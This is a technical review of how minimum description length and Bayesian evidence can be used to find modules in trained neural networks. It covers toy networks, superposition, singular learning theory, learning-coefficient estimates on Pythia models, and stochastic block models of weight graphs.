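# Compression criteria for discovering modular structure in trained neural networks

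## What counts as a module, and what finding one requires

An artificial neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A designer fixes the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are correct. The trained network may contain parts that do separate jobs, but its weights are not labeled by part.

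Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, want such parts because large networks are too big to study whole. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the work as decomposing a network, describing the pieces and validating the descriptions. Decomposition is already a problem because the pieces that designers build in, such as single neurons or whole layers, are poor choices. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one representation may spread over several layers.

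Compression criteria select the division of a network into modules that allows the shortest description of the network. This is the principle of minimum description length (MDL). A Bayesian counterpart selects the most probable division. It is unsettled whether the division with the shortest description also identifies the network's real working parts, and the answer depends on what one means by a part.

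### A small network with two jobs

Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change.

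Consider a network with three inputs: a number between -1 and 1, and two switches that are each 0 or 1. One output is the absolute value of the number, and the other is the exclusive-or of the switches, which is 1 when exactly one switch is on. The network needs only four hidden neurons. Two are used for the absolute value. One passes the number on when it is positive, the other passes on its negation when it is negative, and the output adds them. The other two are used for the exclusive-or. One counts the switches that are on, the other is active only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the count.

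This network has three inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, which allows twenty weights. Ten of them are zero, exactly those that would have linked one job to the other. We call it the divided network.

### Structural modules, functional modules and circuits

A module is a part of a network that one can describe largely without reference to the rest. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the definition of modularity an open problem and sort existing approaches into two families. Structural approaches define a module by its connections, with many inside it and few to the rest of the network, while functional approaches define it by the job it does.

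A circuit is different from a module. The term "circuit" came into interpretability with *Zoom In* (2020), and it now usually means a subgraph of the network's computation that reproduces one behaviour chosen by the researcher. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual test, which is that the behaviour should survive when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Ablating part of a computation means removing or replacing it, typically by setting activations to zero or to their average. The definition allows two circuits to share neurons.

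In the divided network these distinctions are idle. The same two pairs of neurons are the structural modules, the functional modules and the circuits.

We can rebuild the network with shared neurons. Each job keeps one private neuron. One passes on the number when it is positive, and the other is active only when both switches are on. Two shared neurons replace the rest. The first computes 1 plus the number plus both switches, and the second computes 1 minus the number plus both switches. Neither total ever falls below zero, so the ReLU never alters them. Half their difference is the number, and half their sum, minus 1, is the count of switches that are on. Together with the private neurons, these values produce both outputs exactly as before. We call this the mixed network.

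The table gives the network's outputs when the number is one half and both switches are on, first with the network intact and then under three ablations. Each ablation holds some quantity at its average over all inputs.

| Ablation | Absolute value (correct: 0.5) | Exclusive-or (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| First shared neuron | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Difference between the shared neurons | 1 | 0 |
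| Sum of the shared neurons | 0.5 | −1 |

Ablating either shared neuron damages both jobs. Ablating the difference between the two shared neurons damages only the absolute value, and ablating their sum damages only the exclusive-or. So the mixed network still has two clean functional modules, but they are made of combinations of neurons. Structurally, the network has no good cut, because the shared neurons connect to every input and both outputs. The circuits also overlap, since each consists of one private neuron and both shared ones.

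Trained networks show the same arrangement. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks (which process input step by step) trained on eleven small cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation and looked for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first task and damage to another part impairs only the second. In networks built on tanh, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on the dissociation index. Parts found after rotating the activation space scored 0.37, and those found after a more general linear change of coordinates scored 0.47. Saha and colleagues named the two tasks before the search began, which made it much easier than finding modules without knowing what to look for.

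A network can also have modular structure without specialized function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) joined two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, each group needed to recognise its own digit and learn only whether the other group's digit was odd or even. They varied the number of links between the groups and measured separation with a standard wiring score, which has a maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. Networks that scored above 0.4 still showed only weak specialization, although at 0.4 only about one in nine of the possible cross-links exists, which most people would call well separated. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), reports that two of its three measures of specialization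 began to rise only when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-links existed.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the units. Circuits of this kind are clearly not modules. Those for unrelated tasks shared most of their units. With one standard extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points.

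Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, seem to report the opposite. In five language models, two of which Li and Subramani also used, they found largely separate circuits for grammar and for arithmetic. But they compared circuits as sets of connections, and the mixed network shows how much that can matter. Its two circuits have half of the four hidden neurons in common and not a single connection. The switches add equally to both shared neurons, so their contribution cancels in the difference, and the absolute-value circuit can do without those links. (The tasks differ between the two studies as well, so the choice of unit may not be the whole explanation.)

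### Superposition

The mixed network stores two quantities in two shared neurons, but networks can also store more quantities than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to represent five features, meaning properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the model kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the model kept all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since activating one feature looks like slightly activating its neighbours. The interference seldom matters when features are rare, and the ReLU filters some of it out.

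Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so that features share neurons. It applies to computation as well as storage. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that computing the absolute values of several independent inputs exactly takes two hidden neurons per input, or twelve for six inputs. Narrower networks can still compute them approximately, but the inputs interfere with each other.

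A plain partition puts every neuron into exactly one group. Two neurons form at most two groups, so five features cannot each have their own. The rotation that worked for the mixed network does not help either, because a plane has only two independent directions however it is turned. A coarse partition into jobs is still possible if only features from the same job share neurons, so that grammar features, for example, interfere only with other grammar features. Saha and colleagues argue for this reason that superposition and modularity are separate questions. When features from different jobs share neurons, the modules have to overlap, and a partition cannot represent them correctly.

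### Why a good division makes a short description

Describing the divided network weight by weight takes twenty numbers. Alternatively, we can assign each input, neuron and output to one of two groups, state that no weight crosses between groups, and then list the ten remaining weights. Specifying the groups takes nine yes-or-no answers and saves ten numbers.

A fairer comparison is with a description that marks each weight as zero or nonzero, then lists the nonzero values. That takes twenty yes-or-no answers and the same ten numbers, so the grouped description is still shorter, though by less. The advantage of grouping increases with network size, because the number of possible weights grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, while the number of group labels grows only linearly.

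Real modules are never perfectly separate. A stray weight between groups is listed as an exception, which lengthens the description because it must include the weight's location and size. The modular description can still be shorter overall if there are only a few exceptions. If there are many, listing all the weights without dividing them into groups is shorter, and a compression criterion then finds no modules. Many ways of dividing a graph cannot produce that result. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that classical partitioning algorithms produce the requested number of groups whether or not the groups reflect real structure.

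The mixed network has fifteen nonzero weights, and no grouping of its neurons shortens its description much. But if we describe it using the sum and difference of the shared neurons, it again needs only ten weights, in two separate blocks, plus a description of the change of coordinates. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) made the general point: how simple a structure is depends on how one describes it, and redundancy shortens a description only in the right representation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that classifies animals and their colour. The original wiring mixes the two tasks, while a rewritten version with the same outputs has a separate mechanism for each.

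### Four choices behind every method

Someone who wants to turn this idea into a procedure has to decide what to describe, what code to describe it in, how to search, and how to check the result.

The thing described may be the weights, the activations on some set of inputs, or the behaviour. Behaviour alone is not enough to find modules, because the divided and mixed networks give identical outputs on every permitted input and a score based on outputs cannot distinguish them. Gauderis and colleagues accordingly separate behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. Among methods that examine a network's internals, the choice of what to measure still affects which modules are found. Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs and again by how they affect outputs, and the two groupings agreed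 poorly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights into simple pieces. They accept that interpretability calls for a minimum description length but still ask what kind of description that should be.

The code determines which parts a description may mention and how many bits each one takes. One code may allow only groups of neurons, while another allows directions in activation space or pieces of weight matrices. In Bayesian terms, the code is the prior, the probabilities given to structures and parameters before seeing the data. It also governs how many parts are found. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the user choose that number, and raising it from 10 to 20 splits a single writing module in a Qwen language model into separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Neither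 number is wrong, but a compression score would accept the finer division only if it shortened the rest of the description by more bits than the code needs to describe the extra modules.

Finding modules also requires searching through the possible groupings of neurons. Four neurons can be grouped in fifteen ways, and twenty neurons in about 52 trillion. Amer and Maul note that finding the best division by the standard wiring score is NP-complete, which means that no known method is both fast and guaranteed to succeed. Practical methods look for a good division rather than the best one, so a bad result may be due to the search rather than the score.

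Checking a proposed module requires evidence that its score does not already use. Ablation is the obvious test when the score is computed from weights, but it is much less independent evidence when the method used ablation to find the module.

### What it would mean to recover the modules

When an experimenter has built modules into a network, a method recovers them if it returns the planted structure, regardless of how it names or orders the parts. In the divided network, the parts are the two pairs of neurons. In the mixed network, they are the sum and the difference, so a method that can only group neurons will fail however well it searches.

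A network trained on a modular task may not be modular itself. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of all the solutions to a modular problem. So if a method doesn't find two modules in a network trained on two unrelated tasks, the method may be right. Experimenters can be sure of the structure if they set the weights by hand, but no training procedure would have produced the resulting network.

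An ordinary trained network has no known correct division into modules against which to check a proposed one. Researchers instead ask whether a division is short to describe, whether it preserves behaviour, whether ablating one part spares the others, and whether different runs or methods agree. These tests are weaker than they look. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examines models in which two circuits with little overlap both reproduce the same task, so preserving behaviour cannot single out one of them. Agreement between methods can also be poor. When Li and Subramani extracted circuits with two standard methods, the two circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from zero to one. Circuits for different tasks, extracted with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56.

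There may also be no true mechanisms to recover. Bushnaq and colleagues list the properties that would make their pieces strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, and add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

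## How description length and Bayesian evidence score a structure

The nine yes-or-no answers that sort the divided network into two groups form a code, as does the list of weights that follows. A compression criterion adds up the lengths of such codes. Comparing two structures fairly requires a rule for how long each code should be, and probability theory provides that rule.

### Codes and probabilities

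Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which of several models describes some data, and they have agreed on a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, for each model. The receiver has to know where a codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of ℓ bits therefore uses up every longer string that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^−ℓ of all long strings. These fractions cannot add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality. Probabilities obey the same limit, so any set of code lengths defines probabilities p = 2^−ℓ, and any set of probabilities defines code lengths ℓ = −log₂ p, up to rounding to whole bits. For example, models with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

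Choosing a prior is therefore equivalent to choosing a code. The nine answers for the divided network correspond to a uniform prior over the 512 possible assignments.

Once the receiver knows the model M, the sender uses it to encode the data D, at a cost of −log₂ p(D|M) bits. The whole message has the length

L(M) + L(D|M) = −log₂ p(M) − log₂ p(D|M) = −log₂ [p(M) · p(D|M)].

Jorma Rissanen introduced the MDL principle with this two-part code in 1978, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) recounts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of M given the data D is p(M) · p(D|M) divided by a number that is the same for every model. So the model with the shortest total description is the most probable, and a model whose total description is 10 bits shorter than another's is about a thousand times as probable.

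Most models also have adjustable parameters, which the sender must account for too. For example, a sender reporting twenty coin tosses, sixteen of them heads, needs one bit per toss under a fair-coin model, or 20 bits in total. A more flexible model gives equal probability to nine possible values for the probability of heads, from 0.1 to 0.9. Stating the best value, 0.8, takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, and the tosses then take 14.4 bits, for a total of 17.6.

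This is slightly wasteful, because 0.7 or 0.9 would have encoded the same tosses almost as well. The sender can instead average the probability of the tosses over all nine values and build a single code from the average, which takes 16.5 bits. That average is the Bayesian evidence. For parameters θ that vary continuously, it is

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|θ, M) · p(θ|M) dθ.

The evidence already penalizes flexibility. With ten heads in twenty tosses, the open-bias model needs 21.7 bits and the fair coin still needs 20. The flexible model includes the fair coin as one of its nine cases, but it needs more bits because it spreads its probability over many sequences that did not occur.

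The prior in such a code need not be a belief. Grünwald and Roos point out that someone may assign short codes to sparse models only in the hope that one will be adequate. If none is, the description will be longer than necessary.

### Sending a network without sending its weights

The sender can also reach 16.5 bits without stating a bias. Before each toss, the sender and receiver both predict it by averaging the nine values, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Encoding the toss then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The product of the twenty probabilities equals the evidence, so the total length is the same.

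This is prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), and it works with any predictor that learns as it goes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for neural networks. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a network and the same training algorithm. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the correct labels. She encodes the first label using the network's current prediction. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it identically, and they move on to the next label. The total code length is the sum of the network's losses on the labels, each measured just before the network trains on that label. Bob ends up with the trained network without Alice sending any weights.

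That saves many bits when the weights would take billions to encode. Part of the code length comes from noise that no training could remove, so Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same number of fresh examples. The remainder measures how much information the network absorbed from the training data, and it is close to zero for random labels.

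The prequential code is poorly suited to finding modules, though, because it contains no description of the network to divide. One could use it to compare a learner with built-in modules to one without them, but not to compare two ways of dividing the trained network that Alice and Bob end up with.

### What the data are when the network is known exactly

Twenty tosses are a limited and noisy sample, but anyone who has a trained network's weight file knows the weights exactly and can compute the output for any input.

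The balance between the two parts of the code depends on the number of inputs, n, which the researcher chooses. Let D be the network's outputs on n inputs, and suppose a simple description M of the network needs a hundredth of a bit of correction per input. The corrections take 10 bits for a thousand inputs and 10,000 bits for a million, while the length of the description, L(M), stays the same. With enough inputs, any inexact description gives a longer total code than an exact one, however long the exact description is.

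Gauderis and colleagues respond by minimising the complexity of the explanation while keeping its error below a threshold ε, rather than minimising the sum of the two. In information theory, this is called a rate-distortion problem. Finding the smallest file in which a photograph still looks acceptable is another example.

Their definitions represent the model's syntax as a diagram of boxes and wires. The semantics are the actual functions the boxes stand for, such as multiplication by a matrix. An interpretation gives every box a human explanation, which must agree with the one a person would give after observing only the box's behavior. The interpretation is compositionally faithful if someone could rebuild each box's function from its explanation with an error of at most ε. Every box must meet this bound, so matching the network's final outputs is not enough.

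Complexity, called compositional description length, also has two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and each box's function. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to translate those functions into terms a person understands. A "compressive refinement" redraws the diagram to reduce representation complexity without changing the network's function. Under the parsimony criterion, a refinement improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation.

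The paper's worked example calculates the description length of the animal-and-colour classifier, which has 64 inputs and four outputs. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided map | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared stage feeding both tasks | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| A separate path for colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

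The last step removes one wire and the eight weights that carried the shared stage's values to the colour output. This shortens the description as long as each wire and weight takes a positive number of bits to describe. The advantage over the undivided map is less secure, because the undivided map would be the shortest of the three if each box or wire took 75 bits.

Gauderis and colleagues remove the arbitrary n, but someone now has to choose the tolerated error ε. This is still an improvement, because a tolerated error is meaningful to the person choosing it, unlike an invented sample size. Their treatment of interpretation complexity is weaker. They give no way to measure it, and their guarantee that compression makes explanations simpler for people holds only if the code ranks representations in the same order as human difficulty does, which is most of what one would want to prove. To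 support this assumption, they conjecture that a network that performs well mostly exploits regularities people can understand. They have not yet run the procedure on a large trained network.

### The usual price of a parameter

One can also treat the training examples as the data and the network as the model. The data are then limited and noisy again, and Bayesian evidence applies as usual. The evidence is an integral over millions of weights that is infeasible to compute directly, so statisticians approximate it.

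The usual approximation follows from asking how precisely the sender should state a parameter. With n examples, the data determine it to within about 1/√n, and further digits would be wasted. Stating it to that precision costs about ½ log n, so d parameters cost (d/2) log n:

−log p(D|M) ≈ −log p(D|θ̂, M) + (d/2) log n,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting setting. The right-hand side is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), up to a conventional factor of 2. For the sixteen heads in twenty tosses, it gives 14.4 + 2.2 = 16.6 bits, which is very close to the exact 16.5. From here on, logarithms are natural ones and lengths are in nats, each worth 1.44 bits.

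The formula holds for regular models, which satisfy two conditions given in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026). Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the parameters, must give a nonzero sensitivity in every direction. Models that break either condition are singular.

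Neural networks violate both conditions. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Each of the four hidden neurons in the divided network therefore has a direction in parameter space that does not affect the output. BIC counts all four directions as parameters, which alone makes its penalty 18 nats too large with 10,000 training examples.

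*Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2026) estimates the evidence for a three-parameter model in simulations with n = 50 to 500 data points and 7,000 random draws from the prior. The penalty grew as (3/2) log n in a regular case, as BIC requires, but only as log n in a singular case of the same model.

BIC can still be a sensible way to choose a model in such cases. For factor analysis, a method that explains many measurements with a few hidden causes, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves under explicit assumptions that, given enough data, BIC picks the smallest of the best-fitting models. But the model BIC picks may not have the highest evidence, so we can no longer interpret a BIC score as a probability or a description length.

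### Replacing the parameter count

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces d/2 with a number λ called the learning coefficient. It comes from measuring a volume. Consider all parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. In a regular model they fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in every direction, so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). In general, for small ε, the volume behaves like

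ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A direction in which the loss rises as a parabola adds 1/2 to λ, and a free direction adds nothing. So λ is at most d/2, and in a redundant network it can be far smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn the volume into a code. The sender does not have to state the exact weights, since any setting within the tolerance will do. If those settings fill a fraction v of the parameter space, pointing to them costs −ln v. A tolerance of about 1/n is best, because a finer one costs more to state than it saves on the data. Their theorem follows: there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code, the one built on the true distribution of the data, by

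λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. They call this singular MDL. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. For language, Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption "a severe theoretical weakness".

A model with two weights shows how large the difference can be. Let y = w₁·w₂·x + noise, where the true slope is zero. To keep the constants simple, let x and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, and let both weights lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss is then (w₁w₂)²/2, which stays within ε when |w₁w₂| is at most δ = √(2ε). The weight settings that meet this condition form a cross along the axes, because either weight can take any value if the other is close to zero. The cross covers a fraction δ(1 + ln 1/δ) of the square, which shrinks like √ε · ln(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

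With n = 10,000, the usual penalty is (2/2) ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, and the singular penalty is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 nats. Both formulas leave out constants, but this model is small enough that its evidence integral can be computed. With a uniform prior on the square and data whose best-fitting slope is exactly zero, the true penalty is 2.7 nats. The usual formula overstates the penalty by 6.5 nats, and so understates the model's probability by a factor of more than 600.

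If the true slope were 1/2 instead, the good settings would lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 1/2. Then λ would still be 1/2, but m would be 1 and the penalty would be 4.6 nats, the same as for a regular model with one parameter. BIC gives 9.2 nats in both cases. So in the singular theory, a network's complexity depends on what it has learned as well as on its size.

The learning coefficient in the theorem is a property of the function, so it is the same for the divided network and the mixed network, which compute the same outputs. The *local* learning coefficient measures the volume only near one particular setting of the weights. It may therefore differ between two networks with identical behaviour, which is the minimum requirement for a score meant to reflect internal structure.

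The local version can also compare solutions. Near a minimum with loss L, the leading terms of the code length are nL + λ ln n. Suppose one solution has a λ that is lower by 10, and another has a loss that is lower by 0.01 nats per example. The simpler solution gives the shorter code up to about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one does after that. So even for a fixed architecture, the solution that compresses best can change with the amount of data.

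### Estimates for real networks

Few exact values of λ are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers, and for certain networks with one hidden layer. It derives only an upper bound for a broader class. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an exact algorithm for models with two parameters.

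For anything larger, researchers use sampling. A program starts at the trained weights and takes many small random steps, biased towards both low loss and the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the strength of the bias towards low loss. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge.

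Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates on Pythia, a family of language models with many published training snapshots. They used models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compressed each snapshot by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of values. They then looked for the fewest values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Snapshots with a higher estimated coefficient needed more bits. The relation was nearly linear over a wide range of training, with R² values of 0.98 or more (1 is a perfect fit).

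Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. When they removed attention heads at random, the curves were too jagged to compare with the coefficient.

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, both quantities rise during training, and plotting the bits against the training step gives similar curves. Second, the absolute values are far too low. By the paper's formula, the bits needed per weight at this tolerance are roughly λ/d. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so a model with a billion weights should need less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of two values already takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues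 list "unrealistic values for large networks" among the open problems. The experiment supports using the estimates to rank snapshots of one model, but not reading them as description lengths.

### One component at a time

A single coefficient for the whole network cannot reveal its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a refined coefficient, computed for one component at a time while all other weights are held fixed. It can also be computed on different data, for example by measuring the loss only on computer code.

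Wang and colleagues used the attention heads of a small two-layer language model as their components. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads attend to the previous token, induction heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and "multigram" heads memorise common short sequences. Wang and colleagues tracked each head's coefficient through training and grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters matched the head types, which they had determined separately. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, while heads with high coefficients had memorised more sequences, as one would expect if the coefficient behaves like a description length.

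Measuring the coefficient on different data distinguished the heads further. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, and ablating it did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and syntax. The method also pointed to a previously unknown circuit, in which first-layer heads lose some of the sequences they had memorised and start to support second-layer heads, including one that matches nested brackets. Ablation experiments confirmed this change.

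None of this finds modules in the sense of parts that can be described separately from the rest. The architecture supplies the heads, so the method cannot discover a unit smaller than a head or spread over several. The clusters also group heads of the same kind rather than heads that work together. For example, an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the two end up in different clusters. The clustering also needs a record of all of training, since Wang and colleagues could not confidently sort the heads from their final values.

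Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) ran a stricter test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used intervention alone to identify the circuit that closes nested brackets in Pythia-1B, and only then compared it with the geometry. The circuit had 26 of the model's 144 components (heads and blocks of neurons). To check the circuit, they removed the directions that carry the stack of open brackets. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60.

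In the fully trained model, the estimated coefficients ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. They also found that the usual sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, well outside the region where the model still makes the same predictions, so they had to confine their own samples to that region.

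The results during training are less encouraging for detecting a module as it forms. Ji and colleagues computed the quantity closest to λ, a count of the directions in which a component's weights are constrained. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of ablation for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for components in it. They attribute the weaker correlation to circuit components becoming more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which does not change the count.

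One measurement by Ji and colleagues bears on how to divide a network. If two parts are independent, their joint coefficient should equal the sum of their separate ones, and if they are coupled it should be lower, though the paper shows this only for a quadratic loss. The size of the gap could in principle score a proposed division. They measured it for the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, which are heavily redundant, since ablating all eight together does far more damage than the separate ablations add up to. The joint estimate was only 5.8 per cent below the sum, which is a small gap for such a closely linked group. With estimates this uncertain, it would be hard to base a search on the gap.

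Another method based on singular learning theory groups components by their response to data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities, which measure how the loss on a token varies together with a quantity belonging to one component as the sampler moves the weights. Factorising a table of these values by token and component pairs patterns in the text with combinations of components. Earlier studies cited in the paper used this method to match induction patterns to the heads of the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. The method groups components by shared work, which the clusters of Wang and colleagues did not do, but it does not use description length to choose the groups.

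## Block models of the weight graph

Wang and colleagues clustered attention heads, which the architecture already defines as units. The stochastic block model can find groups of neurons without such predefined units, using description length to choose both the members of each group and the number of groups. It is a random-graph model in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. Researchers have long fitted it to social networks, food webs and sports schedules. To fit it to a neural network, they first have to turn the network into a graph.

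### From weights to edges

The nodes of the graph are the network's inputs, neurons and outputs, which we call units. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) draws an edge between two units when the absolute value of the weight between them is at least a threshold ξ. The graph therefore ignores a weight's sign and how far its absolute value exceeds ξ. It also leaves out the neurons' biases.

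In a ReLU network this rule is partly arbitrary, because rescaling a neuron changes its weights but not the network's outputs. If ξ is 0.3 and the rescaling divides the outgoing weights by 10, a weight of 1 falls to 0.1 and its edge disappears. The same function therefore has many graphs unless the researcher first fixes every neuron's scale. Watanabe and colleagues used sigmoid neurons, whose S-shaped response rules out this rescaling.

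Description length cannot be used to choose ξ, because it compares descriptions of the same data and changing the threshold changes the graph. Choosing ξ to minimize description length would always favor a threshold that removes every edge, which would make the description useless. Some versions of the block model also encode the sizes of the weights, which would avoid the need for a threshold. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (Peixoto, 2019) mentions these versions among the model's extensions.

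### Groups that share connections

Many methods look for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest. This cannot work within a layer, because units in the same layer never connect to each other. The two absolute-value neurons of the divided network have no edge between them, but they belong together because both receive the number and feed the same output. Yan (2016), in *Bayesian Model Selection of Stochastic Block Models*, gives the example of predators in a food web, which form a group because they eat similar prey, not because they eat each other. The block model can represent such groups because it allows any pattern of densities between groups.

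A group that spans several layers can have dense links inside, like each half of the divided network. But the architecture rules out most of the missing links in a layered graph, and a block model that ignores this will mainly recover the layers. For example, two layers of 8 units might have 32 of the 64 possible edges between them. If we treat this as an ordinary graph of 16 nodes, separating the layers shortens its description by almost 10 bits, even though we already knew the layers. The code below therefore takes the layers as known and counts only pairs of units in adjacent layers.

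A block model would put the two shared neurons of the mixed network in one group, because their connections are identical, and would miss their sum and difference. Peixoto also describes an overlapping version, in which a unit can belong to several groups. This version could assign the shared neurons to both jobs, but it still could not express the change of coordinates to their sum and difference.

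### The code

Let A_ij be 1 if units i and j have an edge and 0 if not, and let b_i be the group of unit i. If p_rs is the probability of an edge between a unit in group r and a unit in group s, the probability of the whole graph is

P(A | p, b) = ∏ p_rs^(A_ij) · (1 − p_rs)^(1 − A_ij), with r = b_i and s = b_j,

where the product runs over all permitted pairs of units. The M possible edges between two groups are thus like M tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. If m of them are present, averaging over all biases with a uniform prior gives

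1 / [(M + 1) · C(M, m)],

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to place m edges in M positions. In code lengths, this means log₂(M + 1) bits for the number of edges and log₂ C(M, m) bits for their positions.

The receiver also needs the division of units into groups. In Yan's encoding, dividing n units into k groups takes log₂ C(n + k − 1, k − 1) bits to specify the group sizes n₁, …, n_k and log₂ [n! / (n₁! · … · n_k!)] bits to specify which units belong to each group. Yan treats ordinary graphs, but in a layered network the sender can encode the division separately for each layer.

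### Two small graphs with planted groups

Suppose each layer of 8 units consists of two groups of four, and each group in the first layer has a partner in the second. Edges between partners count as within-group edges. The table gives code lengths in bits for this graph, which has 32 edges, and for a version with 16 units per layer and 128 edges. In the rows marked "noisy", the edge density is 0.75 within groups and 0.25 between them.

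| Graph and description | Groups | Edge counts | Edge positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units, no groups | 0 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| 8 units, all edges within groups | 18.6 | 16.3 | 0 | 34.9 |
| 8 units, noisy groups | 18.6 | 16.3 | 43.3 | 78.3 |
| 16 units, no groups | 0 | 8.0 | 251.7 | 259.7 |
| 16 units, noisy groups | 35.5 | 24.1 | 195.2 | 254.7 |

(Rounding makes two of the totals differ from their sums by 0.1.)

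For the smaller noisy graph, the sizes of the two groups in a layer take log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits, and the choice of four units out of eight takes log₂ 70 = 6.1 bits, so both layers together take 18.6 bits. Each of the four pairs of groups has 16 possible edges, and the number of edges present in each pair takes log₂ 17 = 4.1 bits. Placing 12 edges in 16 positions, or 4 edges in 16, takes 10.8 bits, so the placements for all four pairs take 43.3 bits.

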